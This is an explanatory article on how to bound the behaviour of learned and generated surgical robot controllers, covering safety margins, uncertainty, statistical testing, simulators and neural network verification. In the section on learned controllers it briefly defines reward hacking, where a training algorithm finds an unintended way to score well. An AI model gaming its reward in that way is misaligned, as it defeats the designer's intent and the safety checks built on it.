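# Bounding the behaviour of learned and generated robot controllers before deployment, with surgery as the test case

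## What does it mean to bound a robot controller's behaviour?

A robot controller, or policy, is the function that turns what a robot senses into its next command. On a surgical robot, it might take a camera image and the angles of the arm's joints and output a small displacement of the instrument tip, many times a second. Bounding its behaviour means establishing a limit on what the robot will do while the controller is running, and stating the conditions under which the limit holds. For example, a bound might state that the tip stays at least 2 mm from the artery as long as the artery moves less than 0.5 mm between images. A report that the robot did well in trials is not a bound, because it doesn't establish a limit on what the robot will do.

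Engineers traditionally wrote controllers by hand from equations for the arm and its motors, and could use the same equations to work out how the arm would respond. Increasingly, they fit controllers to data or have a generative model produce them, so nobody has written down what the robot will do in every situation. Engineers try to establish limits on the robot's behaviour through statistical testing, mathematical proof and monitoring during operation. Surgery is a hard test for these methods because the margins are a few millimetres and soft tissue moves.

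### The closed loop and a 2 mm margin

Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, distinguish open-loop controllers, which compute their commands before the robot moves, from closed-loop controllers, which compute them from information that arrives during operation. The term "closed loop" also covers the whole system of controller, robot and surroundings, in which each command affects what the robot senses next. Errors can build up in such a loop, so bounding each command does not by itself bound the robot's behaviour over a whole run. For example, if an instrument's tip drifts half a millimetre towards a vessel, the next image looks slightly less like the training images, and the next command may be slightly worse.

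Suppose an instrument tip must stay at least 2 mm from a blood vessel. Let x be the state of the closed loop (the tip's position and velocity, and the vessel's position) and d(x) the distance from the tip to the vessel wall. The safe set is all states with d(x) ≥ 2 mm, and the space closer to the vessel is a no-go zone. A run is safe if d(x) ≥ 2 mm at every moment, or equivalently if the closest approach, m, is at least 2 mm. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes signal temporal logic, a formal language for such requirements that also scores by what margin a run meets or violates them. A run with m = 2.3 mm scores +0.3, and one with m = 1.6 mm scores −0.4.

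### Learned and generated controllers

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the controller by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. A designer might award points for progress along a cut and deduct points for nearing the vessel. The algorithm then determines how to trade one against the other, and it may find a way to score well that the designer never intended, which is called reward hacking. Imitation learning uses no reward and fits the controller to recorded demonstrations, which pair sensor readings from the surgeon's side of the robot with the surgeon's actions.

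A diffusion policy usually learns by imitation. It starts from random numbers and repeatedly removes noise until a short sequence of plausible movements remains. This suits tasks with several good solutions, such as passing a vessel on the left or right, but the same scene can yield a different movement each time. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output motor commands (Zollo and Zemel, 2025, *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*). Developers typically build them on a model already trained on images and text. OpenVLA, an open model of this type, divides each of seven dimensions of movement into bins and picks the most probable bin for each.

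A generated controller is a control program, plan or action sequence that a generative model produces, such as a routine for pulling back a flap of tissue. People can read a program, which makes it easier to check. But the model may write a new program for each operation, and tests of earlier programs don't show that the new one is safe.

Any of these procedures can finish without satisfying the 2 mm requirement. Even if every demonstration meets it, the fitted controller may violate it in a scene that no demonstration covered. Manganaris and colleagues note more generally that rewards and demonstrations come without guarantees.

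How much this matters depends on whether the surgeon or the controller is moving the instrument. *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* (Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, 2021) sorts systems by level. At Level 0 the robot only reproduces the surgeon's movements. At Level 1 it assists, for example by resisting motion into a forbidden region. At Level 2 it carries out one task to the surgeon's specification, at Level 3 it also plans that task and updates the plan as it goes, and at Level 4 it plans and executes a series of tasks under supervision. From Level 2 upwards the controller has to keep the 2 mm. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) found 49 surgical robots with US clearances from 2015 to 2023 and placed 42 at Level 1, four at Level 2 and three at Level 3. The levels are not always applied consistently. Lee and colleagues put a bone-milling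 robot at Level 3, while a 2026 article, *Surgery 4.0*, counts bone milling as Level 4.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Sensing is the most obvious source of error. Attanasio and colleagues cite a method that located needles under ultrasound to within 1.70 mm. The figure predates 2021, but it shows how large the error can be relative to a 2 mm margin. If the estimated distance could be as much as 1.7 mm too large, the controller would have to keep an estimated distance of 3.7 mm to ensure an actual distance of at least 2 mm.

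The robot adds its own error because cables stretch and motors lag, so the tip does not go exactly where it is commanded to go. In another experiment that Attanasio and colleagues review, a robot cut around a marked target on a phantom, an artificial stand-in for tissue. The intended minimum margin was 4 mm, but the robot achieved 3.67 ± 0.89 mm.

Soft tissue is harder still to plan for, because it shifts between the scan and the operation and keeps shifting during it. A vessel that was 6 mm from the planned path on the scan may be 3 mm away once the surgeon has pulled the organ aside. Yip and Das (2017), in *Robot Autonomy for Surgery*, attribute the early success of robots in orthopaedics to the stiffness of bone, which lets a plan drawn on a scan still fit the patient during surgery.

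The controller may also have too little data for some situations, such as three demonstrations near a branching vessel compared with three hundred near a straight one. Finally, conditions may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike any in training, because of a new camera, a different patient population, or blood over a field that was always dry in the laboratory.

Researchers sort these sources into two kinds. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the standard account, in which aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more information could reduce. Its examples are the result of a coin toss and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who doesn't know Swahili may be equally unsure of both, but could resolve the second by checking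 a dictionary.

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic can depend on what the controller measures. A vessel's pulsation is random scatter to a controller that has only a camera, but much of that scatter becomes predictable if the controller also receives the patient's heart signal. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty together, notes that measuring an extra feature can reduce uncertainty that counted as aleatoric. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that researchers use the two terms for more concepts than two terms can distinguish.

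The most useful refinement for surgery comes from *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026), which constructs a case where a hidden coin fixes the answer to one question, while every training example concerns another question that the coin doesn't affect. All the uncertainty about the first question is lack of knowledge. A single observation of the right sort would remove it, but no amount of further training data of the same kind would reduce it. Similarly, a thousand more demonstrations on a dry phantom would teach the controller very little about a vessel under blood, while a few recordings of bleeding might teach it a lot.

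### Four claims that sound alike

Calling a controller "safe to 2 mm" may mean any of four things. Let w stand for everything in a run that the starting state does not determine, such as sensor noise, tissue motion and any random draw inside the controller. The closest approach m depends on the starting state and w.

- **Worst-case claim.** For every starting state in a set X and every w in a set W, m ≥ 2 mm. This quantifies over all states and disturbances in the two sets, likely or not.
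- **Probability claim.** For a new run drawn from a stated distribution, P(m ≥ 2 mm) ≥ 1 − α. This quantifies over runs, weighted by how often they occur. If a team has computed a safety margin from data, the probability averages over the data it might have collected as well as over the new run.
- **Confidence claim.** With probability at least 1 − δ over the data collected, the controller and margin that result satisfy P(m ≥ 2 mm) ≥ 1 − α on new runs. Here α limits failures in use, and δ limits the chance that the data misled the team.
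- **Test record.** In N runs, m was at least 2 mm each time. This quantifies over those N runs and nothing else.

The test record offers the weakest guarantee. A controller that enters the no-go zone in one run out of 100 still has about a 60% chance of getting through 50 test runs without a breach (0.99 to the power 50). Falsification, a deliberate search for failures, is more targeted than random testing but can still miss them. Manganaris and colleagues note that it too offers weaker guarantees than verification.

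The difference between the probability claim and the confidence claim is easier to miss. Suppose a team makes 19 runs and records the camera's largest overestimate of the distance to the vessel in each run. The worst is 0.8 mm, so the team tells the controller to keep the instrument at least 2.8 mm from the vessel, as measured by the camera. If the twentieth run comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the twenty, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest. That gives a probability claim with α = 0.05. This assumes that the wider margin doesn't change the errors, but in a closed loop it may, because the instrument now follows a different path. Conformal prediction generalises this ranking argument.

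But some teams will happen to draw 19 easy runs. The chance that all 19 errors fall within the lowest 95% of possible errors is 0.95 to the power 19, or about 38%, and that team's margin then covers fewer than 95% of future runs. So the same data support the confidence claim at α = 0.05 with only about 62% confidence. The 1-in-20 figure is an average over teams, so a hospital that has bought one robot with one margin would reasonably want the confidence claim.

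Neither claim bounds the risk for a particular patient. If fat hides the vessel from the camera in 1% of patients, and the controller breaches the margin in all of them and in nobody else, the probability claim holds with α = 0.01 even though failure is certain for those patients. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe this as the difference between marginal coverage, which averages over cases, and conditional coverage, which must hold for each case. They observe that a patient cares about the reliability of a result in her own case.

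The worst-case claim would rule this out, but only for conditions within the set W. If the proof assumes the vessel moves at most 0.5 mm between images and a cough moves it 3 mm, the proof remains valid but the tip may be inside the no-go zone. A probability claim based on real operations would at least reflect how often patients cough. A worst-case claim over an unrealistically small W can therefore be less useful in the operating room than an accurate 99% probability claim.

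### Why a network's confidence is not a bound

A network that chooses among options usually assigns a probability to each. A probability of 0.97 for the chosen movement only compares it with the other available movements. It does not measure the distance to the vessel, so it does not mean the movement has a 97% chance of being safe.

A model's confidence is also unreliable where it would be most needed. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that a common type of classifier almost always gives high confidence on inputs far from its training data. Their result concerns classifiers, but Zollo and Zemel studied four vision-language-action models in simulation and point out that a robot controller's confidence in the next action can stay high after an irreversible failure. For example, a controller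 may still assign high probability to closing the gripper after the robot has dropped a needle out of reach.

Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, measured how well OpenVLA's confidence separated runs that would fail from runs that would succeed, again in simulation. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would score 0.5. OpenVLA scored 0.4485. Further training on the outcomes of past runs raised this to 0.7327, which still means that about a quarter of such pairs were ranked in the wrong order. The task success rate fell from 58% to 55%.

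Developers can also recalibrate the score so that about 80% of the runs marked 80% succeed. This has limited value, because a controller that succeeds in 58% of runs and reports 58% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no warning before a failure. The score also predicts the wrong event. *VLAConf* (2026), a method for scoring such models, estimates the probability that the current run will eventually succeed, but a run can finish a good suture after passing 1 mm from an artery.

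Training several networks and measuring how much they disagree has the same problem. Young proves that under some training procedures the disagreement shrinks to zero while the lack of knowledge remains. Any of these scores can be used in a bound, but only after someone has checked it against real outcomes and worked out how often failures get past a given threshold.

### Before the operation and during it

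Lindemann and colleagues distinguish offline verification, which examines the system's possible behaviours in advance, from online verification, which takes what has happened so far in a run and checks whether every possible continuation is safe. Online verification may be inconclusive. They recommend using both.

In the running example, a team can settle beforehand whether the tip stays out of the no-go zone under stated premises: this network, this model of the arm and at most 0.5 mm of vessel motion between images. It can also measure error rates on a fixed set of conditions and choose its alarm thresholds. It cannot settle whether tomorrow's patient will meet the premises, because that patient's vessel motion can only be measured during the operation. If the motion exceeds the limit, a safety filter has to alter the command or a surgeon has to take over. *The robotic PIANO*, a 2026 review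 of robotic surgery, calls more generally for each automated function to have a declared operating domain, uncertainty and handover plan.

Checking a controller during operation still requires work before deployment. If the tip approaches the vessel at 10 mm per second and keeps that speed for 0.2 seconds before a stop command takes effect, it travels another 2 mm. If the alarm sounds at the edge of the no-go zone, the tip therefore crosses the entire 2 mm margin and reaches the vessel. The alarm has to sound when the tip is 4 mm from the vessel, and the team can only calculate that distance if it has established the stopping delay in advance.

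## How much can test runs prove?

A test record with no failures is consistent with a range of failure rates, and a short calculation gives the upper limit of that range. The calculation assumes that every run has the same probability p of failure and that no run affects another. A failure can be any event the team defines before testing, such as the instrument tip coming within 2 mm of the vessel.

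### From a clean record to a failure rate

The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A high p makes a clean record unlikely, so the team can rule out every p for which this chance falls below some small δ, usually 5%. The largest p that remains solves (1 − p)^n = δ, which gives

p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

This is an upper bound with confidence 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, fewer than 5% of test series of n runs would be free of failures if the true failure rate were higher than the bound. For large n, this bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. After 100 runs without a failure, it gives 3%, and the exact formula gives 2.95%.

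Solving for n gives the number of runs a team needs in order to support a given claim at 95% confidence:

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failure | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 |

At ten minutes a run, 29,956 runs would take about 208 days without a break. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports that most robotics studies test a controller in only 20 to 40 trials. Forty runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 7.2%.

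### When some runs fail

The right-hand column of the table uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which extends the same reasoning to records with failures. If k of n runs failed, the bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly δ:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i) = δ.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n runs fail. When k = 0, only one term is left, and the equation becomes (1 − p)^n = δ again.

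For example, *An Open-Source Robotics Research Platform for Autonomous Laparoscopic Surgery* (2026) reports 17 successes in 20 runs for a controller trained by imitation. The observed failure rate is 15%, but the 95% upper bound is about 34%. (Published intervals are often two-sided, with 2.5% at each end, and the upper end is then about 38%.)

The result also depends on what counts as a failure. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026), a learned controller completed an appendectomy in three of four live rabbits, with one run per animal. In the fourth, a safeguard on the joint limits stopped the robot at hand-over, before the controller had acted. If only the controller's own failures count, there were none in three runs, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 63%. If any failure to finish the operation counts, there was one in four runs, and the bound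 is 75%. A team should define failure before testing, because afterwards it will be tempting to choose the definition that gives the lower bound.

### Eight gallbladders and 17 steps

In July 2025, Kim, Chen and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and elsewhere published *SRT-H*, one of the most complete demonstrations of a learned surgical controller. The controller performed the clipping and cutting phase of a gallbladder removal on eight organs taken from pigs, and succeeded on all eight. With n = 8, the formula gives 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or about 31%, so the trials can't rule out a controller that fails in nearly a third of such operations.

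The controller has two levels. The upper level outputs a task instruction, a corrective instruction (such as to move the right gripper away from the camera) and a flag that selects which of the two goes to the lower level. The lower level turns that instruction into movement. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the work, reports that the upper level repeats this every three seconds, using the five latest endoscope images. The robot paused for people to load clips and change tools, which a surgical nurse would normally do.

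According to the team's project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the people who recorded the training data deliberately put the robot into bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and then demonstrated how to recover. The trained controller used these recovery skills. In one recorded case, the clip applier reached for both tubes at once, and the controller's upper level redirected it to one. ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans* reports an average of six self-corrections per procedure, or about 48 over the eight organs. Success therefore regularly depended on recovering from an error, and eight operations are too few to establish how often a recovery fails.

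*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the phase's 17 tasks in its account of the training data. The robot grasps the gallbladder, then places three clips and makes one cut on each of two tubes, returning to a home position after every clip and cut. It is questionable to multiply 8 by 17 and claim 136 successes, which would lower the bound to 2.2%.

But the 136 tasks are not independent trials, because the 17 tasks in each operation involve the same organ, dissection and camera position, and each task starts where the one before it ended. If the tubes on one organ lie unusually close together, every clip on that organ is harder to place. The tasks also differ, and there is no reason to expect a return to the home position to fail as often as a cut.

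Even if the tasks were independent and equally difficult, counting them separately would not lower the bound on the patient's risk. An operation succeeds only if all 17 tasks do, so a 2.2% failure rate per task means a 31% chance that the operation fails, which is the same bound that the eight operations gave. A controller that performs each task correctly 99% of the time would complete all 17 in only 84% of operations.

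*EndoRSI* (2026), a study of controllers for steering an endoscope, tested each controller seven times in each pig windpipe. It correctly treats the windpipes as the independent units and the seven attempts as technical repetitions. For a controller that got through all 42 attempts in six windpipes, the bound on its failure rate would be 6.9% if every attempt counted as independent, but 39% if only the windpipes did.

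There is also the question of which organs the 31% refers to. When they collected the training data, Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of the organs because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct. If the eight test organs went through the same selection, the bound applies only to organs that would pass it. (A later section deals with differences between patients.)

### Why repeated looks need a correction

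The bounds so far assume that the team fixed the number of runs in advance. In practice, a team may check the results after some runs and keep testing if they aren't good enough.

Suppose a team wants to show that a controller fails in less than 1% of runs. It plans to approve the controller if the first 299 runs are clean. Otherwise it will continue to 473 runs and accept one failure in total, and if necessary to 628 runs and accept two. A controller with a true failure rate of 1% would pass any one of these tests alone just under 5% of the time. But the team approves it if it passes any of the three, and the chance of that is about 9%. If the team could keep extending the test in this way without limit, such a controller would eventually pass.

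The simplest correction is to divide the 5% equally among the looks. With three looks, each gets 1.67%, so the first look requires 408 clean runs instead of 299.

A sequential test lets the team check the results after every run. It keeps a score that starts at 1. After each run, the score is multiplied by the probability of that outcome under a low failure rate, divided by its probability under a high one. If the low rate is 0.1% and the high rate is 1%, a clean run multiplies the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and a failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. When the true failure rate is 1% or more, the score does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore approve the controller as soon as the score reaches 20, with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

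A clean record reaches 20 after 332 runs, so the freedom to stop at any time requires 33 more runs than the fixed test. One failure along the way raises the total to 587. Badithela and colleagues mention similar methods for comparing two controllers, and these methods also remain valid whenever the team stops.

All of this requires the controller to stay the same throughout testing. If the team retrains it after a failure, the count has to start again. If the team tests many candidates and keeps the one with the best record, it has to correct for that selection. This correction matters most for generated controllers.

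### Approving a controller by posterior probability

In a Bayesian method, the team starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the controller's unknown success rate, and updates it after each run. The team can then use the updated distribution, called the posterior, to calculate the probability that the success rate is high enough.

Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, applied this to controllers that land a simulated aircraft in two dimensions. A landing counted as safe only if it met requirements for position, speed, tilt and contact of both landing legs. Their prior was uniform, so every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible before testing. After s safe landings and f unsafe ones, the posterior is a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution. They approved a controller once the posterior probability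 that its success rate was at least 95% reached 0.95, and rejected it once that probability fell to 0.05. Each decision required at least 30 runs, and testing stopped after at most 100.

They tested twelve versions of the controllers, saved at different points in training. The rule rejected nine, approved one and left two undecided. One undecided version landed safely in about 96% of its runs, but the posterior probability that its true rate was at least the required 95% was only 0.57. A team that compared only the observed rate with the requirement would have approved it. Longer training didn't reliably help. One controller's success rate fell from 89.8% after two million training steps to 78.9% after four million.

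Jiang and Yang list the approval as coming after 74 runs, which doesn't fit the rule. Under their prior and thresholds, a record with no failures passes at run 58 and a record with one failure can't pass before run 92, so no record can first pass at run 74.

The rule also checks the posterior after every run, so the problem of repeated looks arises again. Under the rule as stated, a controller whose true success rate is just under 95% would pass about 8% of the time. Jiang and Yang leave measuring false approvals over repeated trials to future work. A Bayesian would reply that the 0.95 refers to the share of approved controllers that are good enough, which doesn't depend on when testing stops. That is correct if the prior matches the controllers teams actually submit.

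A more favourable prior also reduces the number of test runs needed. A team that counts 40 clean simulated landings as physical ones needs 18 clean physical runs instead of 58. Whether this is justified depends on how closely the simulator matches the real robot.

### Correcting a simulator with physical runs

Badithela and colleagues developed a method, SureSim, that measures the simulator's error instead of assuming it is small. The team runs the controller in n scenes both physically and in simulation, and in N further scenes in simulation only. The estimate of real performance is

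average simulated score over the N scenes + average of (real score − simulated score) over the n pairs.

Suppose the controller scores 78% in the simulation-only scenes. In the paired scenes, it scores 80% in simulation and 70% in reality. The simulator therefore overstates the score by 10 points, so the corrected estimate is 68%. The method then puts a confidence interval around this estimate. If the simulator is poor, the interval is wider but still valid.

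They tested this on a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. For a diffusion policy, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With 60 objects tested both physically and in simulation, plus 700 additional simulations, the width of the policy's 90% interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulations reduced the number of physical runs needed for an interval that narrow by over 25%. For a vision-language-action model with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was a little over 20%. In a third test, the correlation was about −0.05 and simulation didn't help.

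SureSim still assumes that the scenes are independent draws from the conditions in which the robot will work, and that the team picks the physically tested ones at random. In surgery it would also need a simulated copy of each piece of tissue, including how it stretches and tears.

The method is also much less useful for rare failures than for average scores. Suppose 60 pairs all succeed in both reality and simulation. The probability that a run fails in reality but succeeds in the simulator could still be as high as 4.9%, and a million more simulations wouldn't lower that limit. Lowering it to 0.1% without further assumptions about the simulator would again take 2,995 physical runs.

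### Searching for rare failures

A team willing to trust its simulator can use importance sampling to avoid running mostly easy cases. The method tests dangerous conditions more often than they occur in practice and gives those results less weight to compensate. Badithela and colleagues cite its use in assessing self-driving cars.

Suppose the vessel makes a large sudden movement in one operation out of 1,000. About ten of 10,000 ordinary simulations would include such a movement. The team instead includes it in 5,000 of the 10,000, and the controller fails in 500 (10%) of those. Since the movement occurs in only 0.1% of operations, it adds 0.01 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Ordinary sampling would have produced about one such failure, which is far too few for a reliable estimate.

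The estimate depends on the one-in-1,000 figure for large movements. If they are really ten times as common, so are the failures they cause. The estimate also depends on the team having thought of the right danger. Even if the 5,000 runs without a large movement had no failures, a failure rate of 0.06% from other causes would still be possible, six times the rate the team set out to measure.

In falsification, an optimiser can choose each new scene to bring the controller closer to failure. This is a good way to find faults to repair, but the scenes aren't a random sample, so the proportion that fail doesn't estimate the controller's failure rate.

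### Simulators learned from surgical video

Conventional simulators model soft tissue poorly, so some researchers now train video models to replace them. In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) adapted a general video model to recordings from the da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK), a research version of a widely used surgical robot. The model takes the current image and the controller's next 12 movements and generates the next 12 images. The controller then uses the last of these images to choose its next 12 movements, and the cycle repeats. A separate classifier labels the finished video a success or a failure.

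They compared three vision-language-action models, each at two stages of training, on four suturing tasks. Every simulated run began from the first image of a real run. Success rates in the video model correlated with real ones at 0.72 when people judged the videos and 0.76 when the classifier did. However, when people judged, the simulated success rates averaged 14 percentage points too high. The generated video sometimes showed a needle snapping into a gripper that had missed it. When they trained the video model only on successful recordings, the overestimate rose to 32.5 points, so a video model's training data needs to include failures for the model to reproduce them.

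They also ran a version of the SRT-H controller without wrist cameras on three gallbladder tasks. It succeeded in eight of nine simulated trials and seven of nine real ones. The agreement is encouraging, but the comparison was unlikely to reveal a moderate error in the simulator, because two failures in nine real trials are compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about 4% to 55% (each limit at 95% confidence).

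The correlation of 0.72 also measures something different from the correlation SureSim needs, although the two numbers are the same. Zbinden and colleagues correlated the success rates of whole controllers on whole tasks. A simulator can score well on that measure by ranking controllers correctly, without being able to predict which runs will fail. SureSim saves physical runs only when the simulator predicts results scene by scene. The video model is therefore better suited to choosing which controller to test next on the robot than to reducing the number of physical runs, and Zbinden and colleagues regard real-world evaluation as an essential final step. The video model's images are also least certain at the edges of needles, threads and grippers, where a team would have to measure a 2 mm margin.

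## Can a neural network's commands be proved safe?

A controller may fail on an input that testing never covered, even after 29,956 clean runs. Neural network verification instead proves a statement about every input in a chosen set. It treats the network as a fixed mathematical function and leaves out the arm and the tissue, which the next section adds.

A verification problem consists of a network, a set of inputs and a rule for the outputs. The set is usually a box, defined by a lower and an upper limit for each input. For the rule "never command motion towards the vessel when closer than 2 mm", the box contains every distance from 0 to 2 mm, combined with every possible value of the other inputs. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that the network obeys the rule for every input in the set. It may instead find a counterexample, an input in the set for which the network breaks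 the rule, or run out of time.

A verifier is sound if it never claims to have proved a rule that the network breaks, so an unsound verifier can approve a dangerous controller. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with either a proof or a counterexample. Without completeness, it can fail to reach an answer even when the controller is safe.

### A controller with two neurons

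Most networks alternate weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is relu, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Consider a controller small enough to check by hand. Its input is x = 1 − d, where d is the distance to the vessel in millimetres, and its output is the speed at which the instrument backs away, in millimetres per second:

y = relu(x + 1) − relu(x).

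Distances from 0 to 2 mm correspond to x in [−1, 1]. At 2 mm, x is −1 and the instrument stays still. As the distance shrinks, the instrument backs away faster, reaching 1 mm per second at 1 mm and keeping that speed up to the wall. The true range of y is therefore [0, 1]. A negative y would mean motion towards the vessel, so the rule is y ≥ 0, which this controller satisfies.

Interval propagation is the simplest way to try to prove this. It carries a lower and an upper limit through each operation. Here x + 1 lies in [0, 2], which relu leaves unchanged, and relu(x) lies in [0, 1]. Subtracting the second interval from the first gives [0 − 1, 2 − 0], or [−1, 2]. This result is sound, because the true range lies inside it, but it doesn't prove the rule. The method bounds each neuron separately, so it doesn't account for both receiving the same x. The lower limit of −1 combines relu(x + 1)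 = 0, which requires x = −1, with relu(x) = 1, which requires x = 1.

Calculating the intervals takes only about as much computation as running the network twice, but the bounds get looser with each layer. Theorists have shown that networks exist for which intervals work well, but according to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), the construction is likely to be exponential in the size of the input domain.

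Linear relaxation keeps track of x. Methods of this kind, such as CROWN and its successors, enclose each relu between two straight lines and then work backwards from the output until only the inputs remain. In the example, x + 1 is never negative, so relu(x + 1) is simply x + 1. The other neuron, relu(x), lies below the line (x + 1)/2 and above the line αx, for any slope α between 0 and 1. This gives

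(x + 1)/2 ≤ y ≤ 1 + (1 − α)x.

The left side is never negative on [−1, 1], so the rule is proved. The upper limit depends on the slope α. It is 2 when α = 0 and 1 when α = 1, which is exact. The α-CROWN version searches for good slopes automatically. Other verifiers use zonotopes, which describe a set by a centre and a list of directions in which it extends. The zonotope formula in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives [0, 1.5] here.

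Bounds for larger networks are rarely as tight. All the slack comes from unstable neurons, whose input is positive at some points in the box and negative at others. The example has one unstable neuron, but an image network can have thousands, and each adds some slack to the final bound.

### Splitting until the answer is exact

Branch and bound removes the slack by dividing the problem. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole box. If that doesn't settle whether the rule holds, it splits the problem in two and bounds each part. It sets aside the parts it has proved and keeps splitting the rest until nothing is left or it finds a counterexample.

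In the example, the verifier can split on the sign of x. When x is negative, relu(x) is 0 and y = x + 1, which ranges over [0, 1]. When x is positive, both neurons are active, so the verifier can treat each as linear and cancel the x terms, giving y = (x + 1) − x = 1. Without this cancellation, plain intervals would still give [0, 2] on the positive half. Together the two parts give exactly [0, 1].

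When a network has only a few inputs, a verifier can split the input box. Halving the range of each of five inputs makes 32 smaller boxes. A small colour image has 3,072 numbers, too many to split this way, so verifiers split on unstable neurons instead. Once every unstable neuron has a fixed sign, the network is linear and the verifier can find the exact answer.

Mixed-integer programming hands the whole problem to a general-purpose optimiser. It represents each unstable neuron by a variable a that must be 0 or 1. For z = relu(x) with x in [−1, 1], the constraints are

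z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, z ≤ a, z ≤ x + 1 − a.

Setting a = 0 forces z to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces z to equal x. The optimiser then finds that the smallest value of x + 1 − z is 0, which proves the rule.

A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combines logical search with arithmetic. Here it checks whether any x in the box gives y < 0. If relu(x) is inactive, y < 0 requires x < −1, which is outside the box. If relu(x) is active, y < 0 requires 1 < 0, which is false. Neither case is possible, so no counterexample exists. In a larger network, the solver also records which combination of neuron settings caused each contradiction, so it can skip every later case that contains the same combination.

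| Method | Sound? | Complete? | What drives the cost | Range in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | Yes | No | Network size | [−1, 2] |
| Linear relaxation | Yes | No | Network size and depth | [0, 2] or [0, 1], depending on the slope |
| Branch and bound | Yes | Yes, for relu networks | Number of splits | [0, 1] |
| SMT or mixed-integer programming | Yes | Yes, for relu networks | Number of unstable neurons | [0, 1] |

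The complete methods can take exponentially long, because k unstable neurons have up to 2^k combinations of signs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of test problems that illustrate this. One set contains 3-SAT problems, a family of logic puzzles, translated into relu networks. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, which most computer scientists believe to be impossible. The other set contains existing networks rewritten to compute the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes them harder to verify.

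### What verifiers solved in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural network verifiers, which the organisers run on rented machines of equal cost. Each problem has its own time limit, typically between 20 seconds and several minutes. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. In July 2026, the organisers presented results for 13 verifiers on 3,373 problems in the main track.

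The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems (94%) by combining linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then applies linear relaxation without splitting, solved 46%. The difference comes largely from splitting, although some contributors had also removed the problems that basic relaxation could solve.

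The table shows the winner's results on six of the 24 benchmarks. The time is an average where the limits varied or where Ladner and colleagues give only a total.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 100% |
| Object recognition from a shifted camera (MetaRoom) | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | 3.5 min | 99% |
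| Image classification (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 88.5% |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 80% |
| Image classification with small transformers (ViT) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 61.5% |
| Image classification (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 100% |

Verification of small controllers has improved considerably. When researchers first tried to verify the ACAS Xu networks, individual checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Three verifiers now complete all 186 checks within the time limit.

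A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The winner proved all 18 rules for a network with 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 for transformers less than a thousandth of that size. Some of the large network's rules allowed only one pixel to vary, while the transformer problems allowed every pixel to vary and excluded the easy cases. Transformers also multiply varying quantities together, and a product is harder to enclose between straight lines than a relu.

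A problem also counts as solved when the verifier finds a counterexample, which shows that the network violates the property being checked. Of the winner's 3,164 answers, 1,182 were counterexamples. On a set of traffic-sign networks, it solved 36 of 45 problems, all by finding counterexamples.

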